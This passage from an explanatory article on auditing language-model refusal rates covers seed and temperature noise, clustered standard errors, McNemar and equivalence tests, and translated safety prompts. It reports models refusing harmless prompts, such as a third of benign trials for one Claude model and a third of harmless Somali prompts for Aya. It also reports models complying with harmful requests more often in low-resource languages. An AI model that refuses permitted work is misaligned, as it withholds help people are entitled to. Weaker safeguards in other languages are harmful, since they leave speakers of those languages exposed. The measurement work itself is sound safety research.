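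The data from a set of 876 prompts don't support Larsen's warning that a benchmark's overall score may be highly sensitive to the choice of seed. Suppose that a quarter of the prompts each had a 50% chance of being refused and the rest always got the same result, which is more instability than the flip rates suggest. Response noise alone would then give the refusal rate a standard error of only 0.8 points, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. With item noise included, the standard error would be about 1.4 points at a refusal rate of 80%.

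Seeds matter more for a topic with few requests. Among 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen acknowledges that larger models may behave differently from these four.

Repeated tries are most useful for claims about a particular request. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues that a few responses per prompt aren't enough to distinguish a model that always refuses from one that occasionally complies. If a model refuses a request three times out of three, the Wilson interval for its chance of not refusing still extends to 56%. This interval assumes the tries are independent, but Broadwater warns that conditions on the provider's servers may affect several responses at once, which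 would make such intervals too narrow.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove the uncertainty

Responses can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text on all five tries for only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge, which ran at its own default temperature. Among the prompts with five identical responses, the judge gave mixed labels to one of 643 for Llama and nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5.

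A model's answer to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0 because computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then change too. A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the additions. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changes in batch size are the main reason commercial services give varying answers at temperature 0. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which an auditor cannot see or control.

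In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a Qwen model at temperature 0 gave the same output for one prompt when run alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of eight its output diverged at the 58th token (a word or part of a word). One prompt can't show how common this is. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a small set of competition problems and about 1 point on a larger set. Calculating with 32-bit numbers, which need less rounding than the usual 16-bit ones, removed nearly all of the variation. The tests covered mathematics and programming, so the effect on refusals may differ in size.

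Even if a model always gave the same response to an item, the auditor would still face item noise, and lowering the temperature can increase it. Miller illustrates this with one-word answers, and the example can be adapted to refusals. Suppose the items' refusal probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the normal temperature, item noise contributes 1/12 to the variance and response noise 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always refuses the items whose probability was above one half and never refuses the others. This removes the response noise but raises item noise to 1/4, so the total variance is unchanged. Asking each item many times would reduce the total towards 1/12 at the normal temperature but would not reduce it at temperature 0.

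Wang saw a similar shift on a coding test. Total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it was item noise at 0.2 and response noise at 0.8. Temperature can also change the refusal rate itself. If prompts' refusal probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the refusal rate is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at temperature 0. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

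### Several responses to one item

Auditors who ask each of N items m times often put all Nm responses into the simple formula, as though each came from a different item. The error this causes depends on ρ, the share of the variance that is item noise. If the model always treats an item the same way, ρ is 1. If all items have the same refusal probability, ρ is 0. Writing the two-part variance in terms of ρ gives

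p(1 − p)/(Nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term from survey research. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would be equally informative.

Suppose that a model's refusal rate is 85% and the correlation between responses to the same item, ρ, is 0.8. One response to each of 100 items gives a standard error of 3.6 points. Four more responses per item reduce it only to 3.3 points, because the design effect is 4.2 and the 500 responses give about as much information as 119 independent ones. One response to each of 500 different items would reduce it to 1.6 points.

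Different items can also form clusters, for example if they are translations of one request or variants of one template. Miller's clustered standard error handles both cases without a separate estimate of ρ:

SE² = (simple SE)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Each s is one response's score of 0 or 1, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses in the same cluster. When responses in a cluster tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If all clusters are the same size, an auditor can get nearly the same standard error by averaging the scores in each cluster and treating those averages as the data.

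Using test results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. On a mathematics test that asks the same questions in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Many multilingual refusal tests also repeat the same prompts in several languages.

The clustered formula needs many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that intervals can fail badly when there are few clusters. A small model answered sets of 100 mathematics problems, built from either 100 templates or 10 templates with 10 variants each. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10. The ordinary 95% interval had about the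 same width in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, a method related to the clustered standard error, raised coverage with 10 templates only to 85%.

A better remedy was to estimate ρ from other data. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 from a separate group of templates, then widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect, which brought their coverage to between 93% and 98%. An auditor can't assume that 0.74 applies elsewhere, because the typical ρ was only about 0.03 for coding tasks that shared a software project.

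### 75 refusals in 75 trials

Seven models in *RefusalBench* refused all 75 control trials. Weidener and colleagues give each a Wilson interval from 95.1% to 100%, which is correct for 75 independent responses. The trials were actually 15 prompts asked five times each, so the lower limit depends on ρ:

| ρ | Effective sample size | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 95.1% |
| 0.25 | 37.5 | 90.7% |
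| 0.5 | 25 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 | 18.75 | 83.0% |
| 1 | 15 | 79.6% |

The 75 responses can't show which row is right, because ρ can't be estimated from identical results. The clustered standard error is zero for the same reason. Results from the main benchmark suggest that ρ is near 1, at least for Claude. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts went from mostly answered to mostly refused. With five trials each, these prompts could account for up to 115 new refusals, and the trials show 112. The safeguards behind Claude's refusals on the controls probably also respond the same way each time a prompt is repeated.

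Weidener and colleagues report a ρ of about 0.022 for prompts, which would make the design effect only 1.09. But they calculated it for a regression that pools 18 models. Two responses to the same prompt in that pool usually come from different models, which often disagree, so this ρ doesn't apply to repeated responses from one model.

The difference matters because the researchers expect a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of the controls. The lower limit is just above 95% with 75 independent responses, but more than 15 points below it with 15. To reach a lower limit of 95%, an auditor would need 73 independent prompts and a refusal on every one. The effective sample size may be even smaller than 15, since the researchers wrote the controls from eight templates. If all prompts from the same template always produced the same result, it would be eight, and the lower limit would be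 67.6%. The type of interval makes far less difference. For 15 refusals in 15 responses, the Bayesian method gives a lower limit of 79.4%.

Repeated trials also narrow the intervals for less extreme rates. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the benign trials, with a published interval of 27.6% to 39.6%. If the model's five responses to each of the 47 benign prompts always agreed, the interval would be about 22% to 48%.

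## How should two models be compared on the same prompts?

Auditors usually send the same prompts to every model they compare. Each prompt then gives a pair of results, and the auditor can count how often the two models disagree. Suppose that models A and B each respond once to the same 200 harmful prompts:

| | B refuses | B doesn't refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 162 | 18 | 180 |
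| A doesn't refuse | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

A's refusal rate is 90% and B's is 84%, a gap of 6 percentage points. The models disagree on 24 prompts, the discordant pairs.

### The unpaired test and McNemar's test

An auditor who has only the two rates has to treat them as independent samples. The standard errors are √(0.90 × 0.10/200), or 2.1 points, for A and √(0.84 × 0.16/200), or 2.6 points, for B. The standard error of the gap is

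√(2.12² + 2.59²) ≈ 3.35 points.

The gap is 1.79 times its standard error, so the p-value is about 0.07.

With the results for each prompt, the auditor can subtract B's score from A's on each one. The difference is +1 on 18 prompts, −1 on six and 0 on the other 176, so the average is 0.06, which is the 6-point gap. The variance of the differences is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, 24/200 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The paired standard error is √(0.1164/200), or 2.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.3 to 10.7 points.

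McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the discordant pairs. If both models would refuse the same share of the population, a discordant prompt is equally likely to be one that only A refuses or one that only B refuses. The 24 discordant prompts then behave like 24 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of six heads or fewer is

[C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ = 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.011,

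where C(24,k) is the number of ways to get k heads. Doubling this to allow for a gap in either direction gives a p-value of 0.023.

This is the exact version of the test. A quicker version divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, (18 − 6)/√24 = 2.45, and reads the p-value, 0.014, from the normal distribution. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive in at most 5% of cases. The exact version's false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it is stricter than necessary and misses more real differences. The quicker version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues favour a compromise called the mid-p test, whose rate stayed below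 5% throughout. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact version's two-sided p-value, which here gives 0.015.

### Why pairing usually helps

Some requests are blatant and most models refuse them, while others are borderline. If the auditor happens to draw many blatant requests, both refusal rates go up and the gap between them changes little. The unpaired formula ignores this and counts the luck of the draw twice. Miller gives the correction:

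paired SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation.

The correlation between A's and B's scores is 0.49 in the example. Miller recommends publishing the correlation so that readers can work out the paired standard error without the results for each prompt.

The two refusal rates alone can't provide it. All the tables below are consistent with rates of 90% and 84%:

| Both refuse | Only A | Only B | Neither | Paired standard error | Exact p-value |
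|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | 12 | 0 | 20 | 1.7 points | 0.0005 |
| 162 | 18 | 6 | 14 | 2.4 points | 0.023 |
| 151 | 29 | 17 | 3 | 3.4 points | 0.10 |
| 148 | 32 | 20 | 0 | 3.6 points | 0.13 |

In the first row, A refuses every prompt that B refuses, plus 12 more. In the third, the models' refusals are almost unrelated, so pairing does not reduce the standard error. In the last, each model tends to refuse what the other answers, so the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the right one to use.

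Pairing also helps little when much of the noise comes from the models' random choice of words, because the randomness in A's response to a prompt is independent of the randomness in B's. Averaging several responses per prompt before subtracting reduces this noise. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems. Two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4. Averaging would probably help less in a refusal audit, where responses seem to vary less between tries.

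The benefit of pairing is clearest for two versions of the same model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a small Llama model on 25,282 questions before and after reducing the precision of its numbers to make it cheaper to run. Accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, with a paired standard error of 0.19 points and a p-value of about 0.00002. An unpaired calculation from the same accuracies gives a standard error of 0.44 points and a p-value of 0.07, so an auditor using it could have dismissed a real loss as noise.

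### Overlapping intervals

Two models can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean that the models don't differ. In the example, A's usual 95% interval runs from 85.8% to 94.2% and B's from 78.9% to 89.1%. These intervals overlap, but the difference is significant in the paired test.

The intervals separate only if the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, which is 9.2 points here. A gap of 6.6 points is enough for the unpaired test, which uses the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors because chance is unlikely to push A's rate far up and B's far down at once. For the paired test, 4.7 points is enough. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference, but overlap is inconclusive.

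### How many prompts are enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a significant difference when there really is one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If d is the share of prompts on which the models disagree, the standard error of the gap is about √(d/n). To be significant, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The number of prompts needed to detect a true gap g is therefore about

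n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/g².

| Share of discordant pairs | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 160 | impossible |
| 12% | 2,350 | 380 | 90 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 630 | 160 |
| 30% | 5,890 | 940 | 240 |

One cell in the table is impossible because the gap in refusal rates can't be larger than the share of prompts on which the models disagree. The exact test and audits with clustered prompts both need somewhat more prompts than the table shows.

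With 200 prompts and 12% discordant pairs, the smallest gap the auditor can detect with 80% power is about 6.9 points. If the true gap between A and B is 6 points, about three in ten such audits would miss it, even with the normal version of McNemar's test.

The auditor has to estimate the discordant share beforehand, from a pilot or an earlier audit. It may be large even for near-identical models, since Larsen's flip rates show that a single model can switch between refusing and answering on many prompts.

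Sampling each prompt several times can make up for a small prompt set if responses to the same prompt vary a lot. In Miller's hypothetical example with 198 questions, sampling ten responses per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Another way to save money is to leave out prompts that every model treats alike, since they don't affect McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a test of about 12,000 questions and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half of the questions, but the rest included 86% to 89% of those on which two compressed versions of the model later differed from the original. In a refusal audit, such trimming changes the estimand. The gap on the remaining prompts will be larger than in the original population, so the auditor can use it to test for a difference but not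 to report its size.

### "Not significant" doesn't mean "the same"

Suppose the auditor had sent half as many prompts and found the same proportions: 81 that both models refuse, nine that only A refuses, three that only B refuses and seven that neither refuses. The gap would still be 6 points, but the exact p-value would be 0.15 and the 95% interval would run from −0.7 to 12.7 points. With so few prompts, the data would be consistent with no gap and with one of 12 points, so the auditor could not conclude that the models refuse equally often.

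To show that two models have similar refusal rates, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first fixes a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. The null hypothesis is that the true gap, in either direction, is at least that large. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the gap is below the upper limit (plus the margin) and one for whether it is above the lower limit (minus the margin). If both are significant at the 5% level, the auditor can call the models equivalent within the margin. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between the two limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

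In the 200-prompt example, the 90% interval runs from 2.03 to 9.97 points, so the models are only just equivalent within a margin of 10 points and are not equivalent within 5. McNemar's test still shows that they differ, because a gap can be real and yet too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, McNemar's test found a difference between the two languages for four models, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models in the analysis were equivalent within a margin of 10.

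An auditor who chose the margin after seeing the interval could thus get either verdict on A and B. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing its margin of 5 points in advance. It justifies that choice by the best models' lead of 30 to 48 points over the next group, and also gives results for margins of 3 and 7. Some researchers instead report the narrowest margin that their data would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) rightly calls this an exclusion bound, because it rules out larger effects but does not show that smaller ones are negligible.

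Claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, and about 71% used too few questions either to detect a difference or to establish equivalence within 2 points.

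If the true gap is zero, an equivalence test with margin m and 80% power needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d/m²

prompts. With 12% discordant pairs, that is about 410 prompts for a margin of 5 points and 2,570 for a margin of 2. Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.28, which gives a power of only about 60%, because the interval can miss the margin on either side. The sample sizes in that paper should therefore be about 39% larger. For two compression methods that disagreed on 17.7% of mathematics problems, the requirement for a 2-point margin rises from 2,730 problems to about 3,780.

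Even a successful equivalence test shows only that the rates are similar. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same score as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. If A and B each refused 12 prompts that the other answered, the gap would be zero and McNemar's p-value would be 1, yet a user who switched models would get a different result on 24 of 200 prompts. Singh recommends publishing the share of discordant items next to the gap.

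### Comparing a model with itself

An auditor can check the procedure by running one model twice and comparing the runs as if they came from different models. The true gap is zero, so the test should find a significant difference in only about 5% of such comparisons. Suppose A answers the 200 prompts again, refusing seven prompts only in the first run and five only in the second. The exact p-value is 0.77, so the test finds no significant difference, as expected. The 12 discordant prompts also suggest that many of the 24 disagreements between A and B may be response noise.

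Kaplan used this null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of whether further training changes a model's behaviour. Two small open models, and versions of them trained on varying amounts of harmful advice, each answered three sets of questions twice. One set had 35 harmful requests, and the others tested whether the model seeks resources for itself and whether it accepts human oversight. In 40 comparisons of a version with itself on each set, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero twice for resource-seeking, once for oversight and never for harmful requests. Chance alone would produce about two in each set.

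Kaplan also reports the smallest change each set of prompts could detect, which for harmful requests was between 11 and 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison. The main model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, refused 87% of these requests before training and 79% after training on correct medical advice. That drop was within the noise, but 35 requests are too few to show that it was harmless. Detecting a 5-point change would take roughly 170 to 760 requests. Kaplan reports exclusion bounds for the comparisons that found no change, and acknowledges that the 5-point reference for interpreting them was not fixed before the measurements.

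An earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), did fix its margin beforehand, at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. It also added a second kind of null test, using a method that speeds up a model but in theory leaves the distribution of its responses unchanged. That test exposed two bugs in the experiment's software that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

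A null test can't reveal an error that affects both runs equally. If a judge misses half of all refusals in both runs, the gap will still be close to zero. A null test with both runs in the same session can also miss differences between sessions. In the October study, the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers. If an auditor tests A on Monday and B on Friday, the null test should compare A on Monday with A on Friday.

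### What the software can't decide

Free software now does most of these calculations. Kübler and colleagues provide a script for LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing language models. The script runs a one-sided McNemar test, which suits a developer checking whether a model has got worse. An auditor who has no prior reason to expect one model to have a higher rate needs the two-sided test.

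The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reads a table of per-item results and returns the gap, a confidence interval and a p-value. It can also compare many models at once and correct for the number of pairs. For McNemar's test, it defaults to the exact version below 25 discordant pairs and a normal approximation with a continuity correction above that. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both as too strict. The library's quick sample-size formula treats the two models' results as independent, so it usually overestimates the number of prompts a paired comparison needs. A slower simulation accounts for the correlation between them.

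Chandrahas warns that the library can't correct for scores produced under different test procedures. If model A had a system prompt and model B didn't, the library would still return a p-value for the gap. The auditor also has to decide what counts as a refusal, how large a gap matters, and which prompts belong to the same group. Weidener and colleagues planned McNemar tests between three versions of Claude Opus on the *RefusalBench* prompts. These tests would treat all 141 prompts as independent, although they were written in groups of three.

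## Is a translated prompt the same test as the original?

To compare languages, auditors usually translate a set of prompts and send both versions to the same model. McNemar's test can show whether the two refusal rates differ, but not why. The translation may be clumsy, the request may mean something else in another country, or the model may be too weak in the language to answer or refuse.

### SomaliBench Eval

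In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) compared how often models refused harmful requests in English and in Somali. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, translated 100 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench into Somali. Four small open-weight models responded to each prompt once in each language, at temperature 0 and with an English system prompt that told them to be helpful, harmless and honest.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the responses as refused, complied or unclear, and Dahir labelled 34 that the judge declined to handle. "Unclear" covered empty, off-topic and incoherent text, and text in an unrelated language. With 100 prompts per language, the counts are also percentages:

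| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 93 points |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 78 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 71 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 40 points |

Chance can't explain these gaps. Llama refused 93 prompts only in English and none only in Somali, and even Gemma's much smaller gap has a p-value of about 2 in a trillion.

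But the refusal gaps are a poor measure of harmful help. Llama, Aya and Qwen together gave 263 Somali responses that weren't refusals, and 243 of them were unclear. Aya complied with 17 prompts in English and only four in Somali, despite its 78-point refusal gap. Even the count of compliant responses overstates the help given. Dahir reread all 30 and found only nine coherent passages written mainly in Somali, all from Gemma.

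Dahir then sent the models 50 harmless Somali prompts and rated the replies by hand:

| Model | On topic | Helpful | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Aya 23 8B | 22% | 2% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 32% | 4% |

Llama and Qwen usually replied in something that looked like Somali, but their replies almost never addressed the question. They failed on harmless questions too, so their unclear responses to harmful prompts are weak evidence about their safety training. Aya refused a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones, so its few Somali refusals hardly show that it recognised harm. Only Gemma clearly treated the two sets differently, refusing 60% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones. Dahir concludes that the study measures how well explicit refusals transfer from English to Somali, and that this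 result partly reflects how well each model knows Somali.

### What else changes with the language

Poor translation is an obvious possible explanation for differences between languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models in seven languages and recorded how often each agreed to open a web page for a harmful request. On average, the models agreed 27.5 percentage points more often in Igbo than in English. Among requests that passed the strictest translation check, the gap was still 23.3 points. Other AI models did the checking because the researchers found no suitable native speakers.

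An accurate translation can still change the test. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, a joint exercise by government institutes, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian evaluators pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so by their standard a refusal would be an over-refusal. They also translated prompts into formal Farsi, although people may write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different.

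Models differ widely in how well they understand translated prompts. Nawal and colleagues asked each model to write an English summary of each harmful request. The four smallest models identified the goal of 99% of the requests in English, 48% of those in Haitian Creole and 10% of those in Igbo. Four commercial models identified the goal of 92% in Haitian Creole and 74% in Igbo. A low rate of harmful answers in Igbo could therefore reflect good safeguards in one model and poor comprehension in another.

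The language also affects how many words fit in a response when its tokens are capped. The four models in *SomaliBench Eval* needed 2.2 to 2.5 tokens per word for the Somali prompts, against about 1.1 for the English ones. Dahir capped responses at 512 tokens. If responses split into tokens at the same rates as the prompts, the cap allows about 470 words of English but only 200 to 230 of Somali. A response cut off by the cap may lack the part that would have decided its label, such as instructions after a warning. Dahir did not record how many responses reached the cap.

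*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of partly translated prompts, counted incomplete responses. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 10% of one model's responses were incomplete, and the share varied by 6.8 percentage points between language versions. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens cut the share to 0.8%. Response length can also affect the refusal label directly. The automatic rule in *LSR* (2026), a test in West African languages, treats any output shorter than 20 words as a likely refusal, so it would count a brief fragment of nonsense as one. Because the rule's list of refusal phrases is in English, it could also miss a longer refusal in the language under test.

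Dahir kept the system prompt in English for both languages, so the Somali prompts came with instructions in a different language, which could have widened or narrowed the gap. Nawal and colleagues tested this effect in four commercial models by translating the system prompt and the descriptions of the web tool. The models then opened pages for harmful requests more often, by 6 points in Chinese and by 11 to 12 points in Hindi, Igbo and Swahili. The English instructions had apparently narrowed the language gap. An auditor who wants to predict how a product behaves should use the product's own system prompt.

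The original and translated tests can also differ in ways unrelated to wording. The English prompts in *SomaliBench Eval* come from well-known public collections, so developers may have trained their models on them, while the Somali versions were new. Three of the four models also ran in a compressed form, which may harm their performance in Somali more than in English. Judges can also be less accurate in some languages.

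### Why dropping unclear responses can mislead

An auditor might try to remove the comprehension problem by calculating refusal rates only among responses that clearly refused or clearly complied. In Somali, this gives 86% for both Gemma (60 of 70) and Qwen (25 of 29), and the gap from English falls to about 14 points for Gemma and 10 for Qwen. Llama's rate is 37% (7 of 19) and Aya's is 56% (5 of 9), though with only nine responses, Aya's 95% interval runs from 27% to 81%.

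Refusal rates calculated only from intelligible responses are probably too high, because refusing takes less skill than helping. A refusal can be one stock sentence, while a useful answer may need several paragraphs. Suppose a model tries to refuse 50 Somali prompts and answer another 50. If 40 of the refusals are intelligible but only five of the answers are, the refusal rate among intelligible responses is 40/45, or 89%, even though the model tried to refuse only half of the prompts.

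Dropping the prompts that a model misunderstood causes a different problem. Suppose a model refuses every blunt request it understands and answers every subtle one, whatever the language. The test has 60 blunt requests and 40 subtle ones, and the model understands them all in English. In Swahili it understands 50 of the blunt requests and 10 of the subtle ones. Among the requests it understands, the refusal rate is 60% in English and 83% (50/60) in Swahili. The model appears much stricter in Swahili only because most of the subtle requests were dropped in that language.

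The auditor can remove this error by comparing the same 60 requests in English, where the refusal rate is also 83%. But this estimates the gap only for requests that this model understands in both languages. Another model would understand a different set, so comparing the two models' gaps would mix differences in safety with differences in language skills. In the data from Nawal and colleagues, the requests that small models misunderstood in lower-resource languages (those with little text online) also had a different rate of harmful answers in English. Excluding copyright requests, the models gave harmful answers in English to 63.8% of the requests they had misunderstood in those languages and 67.9% of those they had understood.

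Comprehension is a post-treatment variable, meaning that the treatment (here the language) affects it. When Zhou and colleagues restricted their analysis to prompts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had understood, one difference between language versions shrank from 5.3 to 4.6 points and another grew from 5.3 to 6.0. They present this only as a check on the main result, because the restricted prompts are a different population. Quality checks had already reduced the main analysis from 300 requests to 190, leaving three of the 20 about chemical and biological dangers and none of the 45 about copyright.

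Removing bad translations is safer if the auditor does it before testing any model and drops each affected item in every language. This still changes the estimand if some topics are harder to translate than others, but the choice of items no longer depends on the models' responses.

### Three outcomes, with bounds

Auditors should instead report refusals, compliant answers and unclear responses separately, each as a share of all responses. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, did this for harmful prompts in English and seven African languages:

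| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Complied, English | Complied, African languages | Neither, English | Neither, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3% | 17.8% | 39.9% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% | 43.4% | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 53.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Grok 4 | 72.1% | 78.7% | 23.1% | 9.0% | 4.8% | 12.3% |

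GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost the same gap in refusal rates between English and the African languages, 38.5 and 37.6 points. But GPT-3.5 complied slightly less often in the African languages than in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 complied more than twice as often. An audit that reported only refusal rates would have made the two models look equally affected by the change of language.

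The unclear responses also limit what an auditor can infer about a model's willingness to refuse. As with blank outputs, the auditor can only give bounds, by counting none of the unclear responses as refusals and then all of them. In *SomaliBench Eval*, where no English response was unclear, the bounds are:

| Model | Somali refusal rate | English minus Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% to 88% | 12 to 93 points |
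| Aya 23 8B | 5% to 96% | −13 to 78 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25% to 96% | 0 to 71 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% to 90% | 10 to 40 points |

All four models give fewer clear refusals in Somali than in English, but only Llama and Gemma show less willingness to refuse regardless of what the unclear responses meant. If every unclear response had been a refusal, Gemma would still have refused ten prompts only in English and none only in Somali (exact p = 0.002). For Llama the count would be 12 to none (p = 0.0005), although none of its 12 compliant responses was a coherent Somali passage. The bounds do not account for chance, so an auditor should add a confidence interval around each one.

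A measure of comprehension helps readers interpret wide bounds. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) recommends publishing one beside every refusal rate. There, two Llama models and Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba prompt, though they had refused many in English. An auditor can measure comprehension simply by sending harmless prompts in the same language, like Dahir's 50, and this works best if the auditor also sends them in English. *AfriGuard* (2026) scores a response's safety separately from its language quality, and gives a model no credit for responses that are too incoherent to do harm. When Nawal and colleagues had an automatic judge sort the small models' harmless responses in Igbo and Swahili, it classed only 18% as refusals and another 79% as unusable or citing the language as the problem.

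### Separating the language from the prompt

A refusal gap may come from a small change on every prompt or a large change on a few. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, distinguish the two with item response theory, which exam designers use to allow for the difficulty of each question. They took ten responses to each prompt in MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested 16 models, most at four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations and 1.9 million responses. They counted a response as safe if it was a refusal or gave only general information.

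The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's general safety, and δ, its adjustment for the language
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ, the general effect of the language on all prompts
- τ, the extra effect of the language on this one prompt
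- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, γ, δ and τ are zero. Suppose that α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0 for all 100 prompts, so the model responds safely 88% of the time in English. In one foreign language, γ is 0.5, which lowers the rate to 82% on every prompt. In another, γ is 0, but τ is 2 for 16 of the prompts. The model responds safely to those 16 only 50% of the time and to the rest 88%, so its average is also 82%. The auditor can trace the loss to 16 prompts and check their translations only in the second language.

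The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising γ by 0.5 and lowering every τ by 0.5 leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose results varied least between languages, and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. They also used a penalty that pulls most other values of τ towards zero. If translation made every prompt slightly vaguer, the anchors would be vaguer too, and the change would be counted as an effect of the language. The method can also choose unsuitable anchors. In a simulation where half of the prompts had become harder in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors were prompts that had become harder, which is worse than picking at random. In a simulation closer to the real data, the figure was 27%.

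The study did not find that models are generally less safe outside English. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 versions of Grok. Versions of the same model tend to behave alike, so it is fairer to count by model, and English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models. Grok gave unsafe responses 22% of the time in English and 12% in Bengali. Incomprehension explains little of this, as an automatic check found it in only about 2% of Grok's responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The researchers treated invalid responses as missing at random, which can't have mattered much because only 0.7% of all responses were invalid. The same assumption would be hard to justify for Aya in Somali, where 91% of responses were unclear.

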